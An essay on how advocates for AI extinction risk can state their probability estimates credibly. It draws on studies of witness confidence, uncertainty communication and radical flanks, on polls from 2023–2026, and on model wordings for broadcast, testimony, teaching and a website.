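Much of this research concerns witnesses in court, whom jurors often have to judge with little other evidence. According to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of such studies, people find an eyewitness less believable when the witness sounds less confident, though the effect appears modest. On that evidence alone, an advocate should try to sound confident.

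Confidence can stop adding to a speaker's credibility once listeners catch the speaker in a mistake. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which adults and young children heard two witnesses testify about an accident. Each witness was right about one thing and wrong about another. One sounded certain both times, while the other sounded certain when right and hesitant when wrong. Both then gave more testimony, always confidently. Adults believed the witness who had hesitated over her mistake, but the five- and six-year-olds believed the one who had always sounded certain, as did adults whom the experimenters had partly distracted.

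Calibration is psychologists' term for the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy. A person is well calibrated if, for example, the events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* cites work by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun, who point out that calibration is a more reliable sign of credibility than confidence is.

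The adults in the experiment could reward calibration only because they found out which statements were wrong. People who hear doom estimates mostly can't find that out. Suppose one advocate says there is a 95% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and another says 10%. The first gives survival a 5% chance and the second gives it 90%, so if everyone is alive after ten years, that is evidence in the second advocate's favour by a factor of 18. But "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" has no deadline, and a decade in which nobody builds superintelligence is no evidence against it. Even so, a listener who remembers only that MIRI said we would all die could count every year without a catastrophe as a false alarm.

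Advocates also make smaller claims that people can check much sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next year. An advocate who is always certain about these claims and often wrong would resemble the first witness. The result with distracted adults suggests that such a record might matter more to a legislator's adviser who keeps track of predictions than to somebody scrolling through posts on a phone, although nobody in the experiment was judging a forecast.

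### Firmness and size

Speakers can be firm about an estimate whether it is high or low. One reader of Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* didn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but agreed that people who voice their concerns should treat them as sensible, not shameful. For this reader, the "obvious and sensible" position could be that the threat is real and society should do more about it, which a moderate researcher can say with as much conviction as Soares states his own view.

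Another commenter thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't share it. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots or is an ideologue, and they feel less free to ask why. This commenter once gave a talk meant to invite objections, and a blogger criticized it for presenting strange beliefs as obvious. Soares agreed that it helps to keep track of what the other person believes and that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. Both commenters were discussing how to speak, and neither reported that MIRI's bluntness had won or lost a meeting or a vote.

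Very low estimates can also damage a speaker's credibility. People often hear that they should act on a tiny chance of something terrible, and many have learned to ignore such appeals. Philosophers call an extreme version of this argument Pascal's mugging. One commenter noticed that critics of effective altruism often believed its supporters worried about AI only because a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss is still large, and regarded that argument as a kind of trick. If the commenter is right, an advocate who lowers their estimate from 95% to 1% to sound reasonable may still be disbelieved, but for a different reason. An estimate of 10% or 25% is less exposed to both problems.

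### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with another 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence explaining that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Higher scores mean more trust:

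| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in either the number or the writers. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number substantially and trust in the writers slightly. When the team repeated the test with unemployment figures, the warning again lowered trust in the number, but this time it did not lower trust in the writers. Halving or doubling the range's width made little difference.

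A larger study of COVID-19 statistics had similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people and found that a numerical range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. People interpret ranges differently, however. Across some older studies of environmental risks summarized in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

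These results suggest that Herd's wording would be riskier than his idea, because "nobody knows yet" resembles the verbal warning, which reduced trust the most. An advocate could instead report that half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of doom at 5% or less and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. When advocates give their own estimates, "somewhere between 70% and 95%" may also sound more trustworthy than "I'm really not sure".

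But unemployment and extinction are very different subjects. Someone could in principle have counted the unemployed, and van der Bles and colleagues deliberately studied uncertainty about facts of this kind rather than about the future. The range in their first experiment was also narrow, extending about 5% above and below the estimate, whereas doom estimates vary so widely that a listener may conclude the experts know nothing. And in the experiments, a single source was describing the limits of its own figure, which can seem careful. The spread of doom estimates consists of people contradicting one another, so it can look like a quarrel instead.

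### When there is a consensus to report

Climate campaigners have relied heavily on agreement among scientists. Sander van der Linden, one of van der Bles's co-authors, and other colleagues have argued that believing scientists agree is a "gateway" to other beliefs. When they told Americans that 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming, people raised their estimates of how many scientists agree. The researchers argue that this change leads people to worry more and to support action. Critics such as Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reply that the message changes what people believe about scientists much more than what they think about climate change or policy.

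AI risk advocates have no 97% consensus on doom to report. They could report agreement on a milder claim, such as the 72% of AI researchers in the 2024 survey who wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority. That would be honest and might help with funding, but few people would infer from it that governments should ban superintelligence. Reporting the experts' median doom estimate could have the opposite effect to the one van der Linden hopes for, since the argument that cited experts' 5% estimate did worst in AI Impacts' polls.

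In *A case for courage*, Soares also suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. This works well against someone who calls the danger a fringe concern, but less well for an advocate defending an estimate of 95%, because the listener can ask the advocate the same question. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, settled on 10–20% after considering other people's opinions. An advocate who cites him as an authority on whether there is a danger should expect listeners to ask why they shouldn't also accept his estimate of its size.

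### Radical flanks

Herd also feared that a few extreme voices would discredit everyone who asks for caution. Researchers who study social movements call it a negative radical flank effect when a movement's more extreme members reduce support for its moderates. A radical flank can also help moderates. A person who wants safety inspections may look reasonable next to somebody who wants to shut down an industry.

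Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the two possibilities in online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all eating of animals and use of animal products. The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and doused meat trucks in blood while some members advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations. The second experiment used climate groups.

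People liked the peaceful group better after reading about a group with radical tactics:

| Attitude to the moderate group | After a group with moderate tactics | After a group with radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Climate: willingness to act | 48.9 | 53.1 |

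The two experiments used different scales, but in both, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. This effect is small. If support follows a bell curve, it moves an average participant to about the 56th percentile. But it is in the opposite direction to the one Herd feared. Participants also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, which fits the idea that the group benefited from the contrast.

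MIRI has radical aims but pursues them with books, interviews and meetings, so the study's comparison of agendas is the most relevant to it. In the animal rights experiment, people identified slightly more with the moderate group if the other group's agenda was radical, but they didn't support the moderates significantly more or less. If MIRI's case is similar, its demands don't help or harm moderate researchers very much.

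The radical group itself did lose support, more because of its agenda than its tactics. Average support for it was 4.46 when its agenda was moderate and 2.53 when its agenda was radical, while radical tactics lowered support from 3.94 to 2.99. This supports the part of Herd's warning about MIRI's own standing. MIRI might reply that it needs support for a worldwide halt, and that weakening that demand to make itself more popular would defeat the purpose.

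Doom estimates differ somewhat from agendas, because people with different agendas can still agree on the facts. Those who wanted better farms and those who wanted no farms could have agreed on how animals live, but an advocate at 95% and a moderate at 10% disagree about a fact. The contrast between them could affect the moderate's reputation and the moderate's warning in different ways. After an hour with someone who expects everyone to die, a senator may find the moderate researcher sensible and also find 10% reassuring. The researcher would then have more credibility, but the estimate would cause less alarm than it should.

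Simpson and colleagues note that their design may favour a contrast effect, because participants read about one group right after the other. If weeks pass between the two, people may remember only that animal rights activists are extreme. Opponents can also encourage the public to lump everyone together, and the reaction to Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026 suggests that they don't need a near-certain estimate to do this. He had said "more than 10%", and critics still called the warnings marketing or a "doom loop". Herd could answer that years of more extreme claims had made the ridicule easy. That is possible, but it weakens the case that a lower number offers much protection.

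### Who praised the book

Soares thinks advocates greatly overestimate how much bluntness hurts them. His main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He described this praise in *A case for courage*, along with some of the ways the sample was filtered.

Soares and Yudkowsky sent unsolicited emails to very famous people, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Several media personalities said they don't endorse books, and many of those invited the pair onto their shows instead. The pair did better with people they were remotely connected to, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Almost everyone in this group thought the issue important, and most offered a solid endorsement. Soares was most impressed by the response from national security professionals. He recalls that they approached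 only seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time.

Five out of seven is unlikely to be luck alone. If only three in ten national security professionals would strongly praise such a book, a random sample of seven would include at least five of them about 3% of the time. But the authors didn't choose the seven at random, and presumably approached people they thought might be receptive. Soares also can't give an overall success rate, because the table where the authors tried to record their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

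The refusals matter more for credibility. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials. MIRI especially needs elected officials, because only governments could bring about the halt it wants. Some officials praised the book privately, but at the time no member of Congress who had done so would endorse it publicly. Soares took the private praise as a sign that society is ready for the conversation. The lack of public endorsements also suggests that politicians still saw a risk in being associated with the message, even when they liked it.

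The endorsements are decent evidence that accomplished people outside AI will seriously consider a blunt argument that extinction is likely if they read it. They are much weaker evidence of how a bare "95%" affects people who haven't read the argument, and most people who encounter the claim see only a title or a clip. The endorsers also may not share the estimate, since someone can call a book important and still put the risk at 10%.

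### Two readings of SB 1047

Soares's dispute with a friend over SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on AI safety, shows how hard it is to learn from political defeats. The earliest drafts gave the state slight enforcement powers, but the legislature removed them before passing the bill. The friend, who had helped write the bill and thought it slightly too controversial, took the veto as evidence that Soares's advice to be blunter had been "dead wrong". If the friend was right, a somewhat weaker bill might have become law.

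Soares thought the bill was too timid. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz as saying that regulations would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance as saying that they would "entrench the tech incumbents". Neither was talking about extinction, and Soares took this as a sign that politicians saw AI as an ordinary young industry. But the quotations are weak evidence about the bill, because both men were federal politicians and had no vote on it.

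Soares admits that the defeat doesn't favour either side's explanation. An event supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation, and under both of these, a mild bill with a muffled message could fail. To tell them apart, one would need to know how a blunter or milder bill fared in the same legislature at about the same time.

Soares and his friends have disagreed about other evidence for the same reason. When Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, some of the friends noticed only Cruz's dismissiveness, while Soares was pleased that he had raised the subject. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. Some of the friends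 thought he was set on a suicidal race, but Soares thought he was considering the real problem.

The friend who had worked on SB 1047 later shifted position a little. Soares had been asking which endorsements would impress people in Washington, and as they came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of what people there consider acceptable to say. This is more useful than praise from an ally because the friend worked in policy and had originally disagreed with Soares. But the friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been blunter. Bluntness that is well received in 2025 might have been poorly received in 2023, before so many prominent people had voiced the same worry.

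### Testing messages

Advocates can use survey evidence to learn what moves the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

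Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 liked them more, but still ranked them only fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this result. They argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, have little intuition for exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They expect a stark statement like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to get attention, but think most people will then dismiss it. They think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, and use the resulting demand for regulation to reduce the larger risks as well.

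This result counts against building a mass movement on extinction, but the test compared themes, not probabilities. It can't show whether including "95%" or "10%" would have made the same warning more or less credible. The method also only ranks the 18 messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them made people keener to act or put them off. And "compelling" doesn't mean "credible", since a person may fully believe that AI could kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children.

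Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could also change a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that had made somebody doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Extinction might likewise have scored better with three different messages.

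The test gives little support to consensus messaging either. Among messages about jobs and children, those that described a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus. The people who ran the test work for organisations involved in advocacy and communications and were arguing for a particular strategy, so a replication by someone with no strategy to promote would be useful.

### Polls before and after September 2026

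Polls give little sign that blunt warnings are discrediting the whole cause. If they were, public concern about AI might have fallen as the warnings became louder. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. MIRI's turn to public advocacy came during those flat years, so it doesn't seem to have raised or lowered general concern by much.

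Concern about extinction has fluctuated more. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to a MarketingProfs report on a smaller YouGov survey. YouGov found that it rose again during 2025. The question is a poor guide to people's doom estimates, because someone may be "very concerned" about an outcome they consider unlikely but terrible.

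The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than any before them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found afterwards that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An online poll for *Politico*, taken only days after the warnings and described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate.

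These figures can't establish a rise since an earlier poll, because the questions are too different. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters surveyed in May and June considered human extinction from AI likely. A "significant" risk may be well below 50%, whereas a likely outcome presumably isn't, and the earlier poll covered only registered voters.

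Quinnipiac offers a better comparison because it asked the same question repeatedly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% at the end of September. The largest rise therefore came before the September warnings, which had no visible effect on this measure. That may be because the question was about daily life rather than extinction.

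Many people seem to accept that AI leaders' warnings are sincere without trusting the leaders. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Neither poll asked about independent advocates such as Soares, who has no AI product to sell but whose estimate is much higher.

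Support for the policies that moderate researchers tend to favour was very high after the September episode. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. When asked about the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the *Politico* poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. These results suggest that extreme warnings have not turned the public against moderate proposals. They don't show that the warnings helped, because the public might have supported safety standards just as strongly without them.

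Voters can also express support in a poll without making the issue a priority. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction, a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. They already believed something close to what the most pessimistic advocates say, and it hadn't changed their priorities. An advocate who raises people's estimates may therefore gain less than expected.

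For policy work, the growing partisan gap in concern about AI may be a greater problem than any general loss of public trust. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Since then the share has risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, and Republican voters may be following him more than reacting to anyone's doom estimate.

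*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from the last week of September in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The parties agreed more about what the government should do. Eight in ten adults wanted it to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. A policy adviser can appeal to that agreement in a Republican office without first settling whether the chance of doom is 10% or 95%.

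## How to state both, and who should do it

Court rules on the Ministry of Justice website require expert witnesses in English civil cases to report both their own opinion and the range of opinion, if there is one. They have to summarise the range, give reasons for their own opinion, and state any qualification it needs. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) describes a clinical negligence case in which the judge severely criticised some of the experts, particularly for failing to consider the range of opinion.

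An advocate who thinks doom is very likely could follow the same rule by giving an estimate, labelling it as personal, and saying how it compares with other people's. Geoffrey Hinton came close to this in 2024, when he gave both his own figure and the lower one he reached by considering what others thought. But a complete statement is long, and most audiences hear only part of it.

### What a full statement contains

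Take an advocate called Nora, who puts the chance of doom at 90%. She wants to compare herself with the AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026, whose median was 25%. A full statement of her view has six parts:

- The outcome: human extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is the survey's wording.
- The date: before 2100.
- The condition: none. Her 90% is an overall forecast, so it allows for the chance that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence.
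- Whether it is an independent impression: it isn't. The arguments alone would put her at 95%, and she has come down a little because well-informed colleagues disagree.
- The group she compares herself with: 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in the field, only nine of whom gave 70% or more.
- The main reason for the difference: she doesn't expect AI systems to solve the alignment problem for us, and some of her colleagues do.

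Nora made the first three parts easy by answering the survey's own question. Because that question also covered catastrophes unrelated to AI, she should add that AI accounts for nearly all of her 90%.

An advocate can make her estimate look less unusual by comparing it with those of safety leaders rather than those of AI researchers in general, whose median in 2023 was 5%. If she has time to mention only one group, she should probably pick the one her audience will assume she speaks for. For example, people who hear her called an "AI safety researcher" will tend to assume her views are typical of AI safety researchers. If she has more time, she should mention both.

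The reason is the hardest part to fit into a sentence, but it is the only part listeners can assess for themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that help locate it. People would lose control of AI only if AI systems had the ability to undermine human control, had a tendency to use it, and worked in settings that gave them the opportunity. Two people can agree about the first condition and disagree about the second. Guests at the February summit disagreed about how well alignment is going, and about whether handing alignment research to AI systems is a real strategy or, as Nora thinks, only a hope.

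### One estimate in four settings

People speaking on air get through roughly 150 words a minute, so a 20-second answer has room for about 50. If a presenter asks how likely AI is to wipe us out, Nora could say:

> "I'm much more pessimistic than most people in AI safety. I put the chance that we go extinct or permanently lose control this century at 90%. In a poll of the field's leaders this year, the typical answer was 25%. Some expect AI to help us control AI, but I don't."

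This leaves out the size of the poll, the fact that it covered every cause, and what her estimate assumes. It opens with the comparison, in words, so that an editor who stops the clip after the second sentence will still broadcast that her view is unusual. If she opened with the 90%, the editor could stop there. (An editor can also cut the first sentence, and she can't do much about that.)

Legislators have more time. They are also deciding what to do, so they need to know how her estimate depends on their decision. Her testimony could include this:

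> "I think there is a 90% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, nearly all of it from AI. That is my own estimate, after allowing for colleagues who disagree. In February, 59 leaders in AI safety answered the same question. Their median was 25%, and half of them gave answers between 14% and 50%. AI researchers in general have given even lower figures. My estimate is higher mainly because I don't believe AI systems will solve the alignment problem for us. I would put the risk at 97% if anyone builds superintelligence this century, and at 10% if governments prevent that."

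The last two figures fit her overall estimate if she thinks it 92% likely that somebody builds superintelligence, since

0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.10 ≈ 0.90.

They are probably the most useful figures in the testimony, because they show how much she thinks a ban would achieve. But the survey has no comparable figures, because it didn't collect conditional estimates. If a committee member asks whether her colleagues would agree with the 97%, she should say that she can't tell from the survey.

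In an introductory course, the main risk is that students will adopt the teacher's number before they can judge it. Nora could begin:

> "I have a strong opinion about this, which I'll share in week four. Until then, I'd like you to form your own. Write down how likely you think AI is to end in catastrophe, and what would change your mind."

In week four, after the students have read people who disagree with her, she could continue:

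> "I'm at 90%. The median was 25% in a survey of AI safety leaders and 5% in a larger survey of AI researchers. If I've taught this properly, you can now explain why somebody who has read everything I have might say 10%."

If the teacher announces her opinion in the first week, students won't mistake her silence for doubt, and they can allow for her bias in choosing the readings. Some will guess her estimate or look it up, but that matters less if they have already written down their own.

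A page on an organisation's website may stay up for years, and journalists can quote it without speaking to anyone. If Nora runs a small research group, its page could read:

> "Our director estimates a 90% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, mostly from AI. This is her personal view, which she last revised in November 2026. Our eight other researchers' estimates range from 35% to 95%. Most people in AI safety are less pessimistic than she is. Among 59 leaders who answered the same question in February 2026, the median estimate was 25%. Below, we explain why we disagree with them and link to their arguments."

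The page needs a date because Nora may change her mind and newer surveys will appear. It also needs the other researchers' estimates because visitors will otherwise assume that everyone there agrees with the director. It has room for the rest of the testimony, including the conditional estimates.

Even if Nora words her testimony carefully, a headline may have room for only one number. "AI expert sees 90% chance of doom" is true, but readers won't learn that most of her colleagues give far lower estimates, or that "doom" includes futures in which people survive. "AI safety leaders put risk of doom at 25%" represents the field better, but a reader who knows the figure came from Nora's testimony will assume she agrees with it. That headline also leaves out the news that a witness told legislators she expects catastrophe. Including both numbers doesn't always help. "Experts put risk at 25% to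 90%" makes 25% sound like the most optimistic view, when about half of the leaders gave that figure or a lower one.

A headline writer who has to drop one of the numbers can still keep the comparison. "AI expert, gloomier than most, sees 90% chance of doom" adds three words to the first version and corrects its worst fault, the lack of any comparison with other experts.

### Leaving the range to others

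Advocates could avoid all this by speaking only for themselves and leaving survey organisations and scientific assessments to describe the range. The MIRI employee who argued with Seth Herd in the comments on *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* favoured this arrangement. The employee thought MIRI's history made it poorly suited to report scientific consensus, and understood this to be partly why AI Impacts was a separate project. The employee saw MIRI's responsibility as making clear whose view it was giving, with phrases such as "MIRI thinks" or "Bengio said".

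This division of labour helps because an organisation famous for expecting doom would struggle to convince people that it had picked its surveys impartially. The employee's case is also stronger now than it was in December 2024, because international bodies have since published large assessments of AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest International AI Safety Report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

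Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think they are implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concludes that loss of control is "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The passage doesn't give probabilities or indicate how many experts hold each view. It cites six works for the first view and four for the second, which a reader could mistake for a rough head count.

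The range of contributors may help explain this caution. The report's senior advisers included Hinton, Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore extinction probabilities. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. People with such different views could hardly have agreed on a number, but they could agree to report their disagreement.

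In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to document scientific "consensus and disagreements" about AI. In the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It is more specific about economics, where it notes that forecasts of AI's effects span an order of magnitude. It also cites a survey of economists and other experts whose median forecast for American productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. The panel could summarise surveys about extinction in the same way, though they are probably less reliable.

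Someone who heard Nora's 90% and then read these passages on catastrophic risk would learn that experts disagree, but would need the surveys to learn that she is far more pessimistic than most of them. The division of labour therefore works only if the same people hear the advocates and see the surveys, and it is doubtful that many do.

Reporters sometimes pass on the disagreement. In 2024 Computer Weekly opened its story on an interim version of the safety report by saying that experts disagreed about some of the biggest risks. Coverage of the UN panel was mixed. The Standard's headline, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, gave both sides of the assessment. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, led with the finding that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause such harm. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 0.1%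 could accept that weak claim, but under that headline it sounds like a forecast. Three stories are too few to show how often reporters pass on the disagreement. Still, far fewer people have probably opened either assessment than saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

English courts require each expert witness to describe the range of opinion, even though courts are much better suited than public debate to letting each expert present only one view. Each side can usually call its own expert, and the judge has to listen to both. When Nora tells a committee that she has studied AI for twenty years and puts the risk at 90%, she is asking it to rely on her judgement, as an expert witness does. A barrister, by contrast, argues one side and leaves the other to an opponent, but doesn't offer personal beliefs as evidence.

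Herd replied to the employee that mentioning the lack of consensus would take MIRI no extra work. That seems right, since Nora can say "Most of my colleagues are less pessimistic" in two seconds without committing herself to arguing in line with the majority. Survey organisations should still measure the spread of views, since an advocate can't do it credibly.

### Joint statements without a number

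An English court can also tell opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. Nora could write one with a moderate researcher who puts the risk at 10%, and a legislator would probably learn more from two pages by them than from either person's testimony. The best-known joint statements about AI have recorded only what the signatories agree on.

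The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns and to publicise how many experts shared them. The MIRI employee cited the statement as an example of drawing authority from consensus, which MIRI had chosen not to do.

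People with very different doom estimates could sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Among eight billion people, even a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so somebody at 1% could want a global effort as sincerely as somebody at 95%. We can therefore learn very little from the list of names about how likely the signatories think extinction is. The signatories had compared AI and nuclear war as priorities, not as probabilities, but the organisers blurred this in the headline of their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

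The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, makes a much larger demand and also gives no number. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

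The first condition makes expert disagreement a reason for the ban, which would stay in place as long as experts remained divided about safety. Advocates usually treat the field's spread of views as a weakness in their case. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can support such a ban without accepting Nora's beliefs about the likely outcome. A critic could reply that the condition gives the most pessimistic experts something close to a veto, depending on how broad a "broad" consensus has to be. That dispute is about where the burden of proof should lie, and neither side needs a doom estimate to argue it.

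The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right. That breadth is useful to a campaign but is weak evidence of expert opinion. A petition records only supporters, so nobody can tell what share of researchers would have refused to sign. Signatures from people who aren't AI experts, such as Prince Harry, also aren't evidence about alignment.

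Leaving out a doom estimate doesn't stop reporters from emphasising extinction. Bloomberg Law's headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), reported only what the signatories had asked for, but The Daily Beast presented the same statement as a warning from the "godfathers" of AI about human extinction.

People who sign joint statements can still speak personally. Bengio signed both statements, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The safety report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent its chair's views, so readers who notice which document they are reading can tell whether he is speaking for himself or overseeing a summary of other people's views.

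### Reasons without a probability

An advocate could also explain the reasons for worrying about AI without giving a probability. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argues that campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids without building the discussion around specific probabilities. Researchers did make estimates, but mostly kept them to academic settings. King fears that people who encounter an unfamiliar danger and an unfamiliar way of describing beliefs at the same time will reject both. It would be better to get them used to percentages on harmless subjects first, with statements such as "60% I'll go to the party tonight".

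One commenter expected people to answer plain warnings such as "it's risky" by saying that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and couldn't see how to reply without probabilities. King replied that by then the other person, not the advocate, has made probability relevant. This is a good reason for advocates to have a number ready but not open with it.

Listeners can check reasons in a way they can't check a number. Someone who hears that companies plan to have AI systems solve alignment can ask whether that has worked so far, and can keep thinking about it after forgetting who said it. But an advocate can be as selective with reasons as with surveys. A talk that gives five reasons to expect catastrophe and none to doubt it will mislead a newcomer about the state of the argument, even if it contains no numbers.

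Nora may also lose less than she expects by dropping the percentage. Another commenter suggested that doom estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If that applies to the odds, her 90% (9 to 1) could be anywhere from 47% (0.9 to 1) to 99% (90 to 1). "Probably" covers nearly all of that range, so she could tell an audience, "I think we'll probably lose control of AI this century, and most of my colleagues think we probably won't." This gives her view and its place in the field without a number. But someone at 60% could say the same thing, so she should still give the 90% to anyone who asks.
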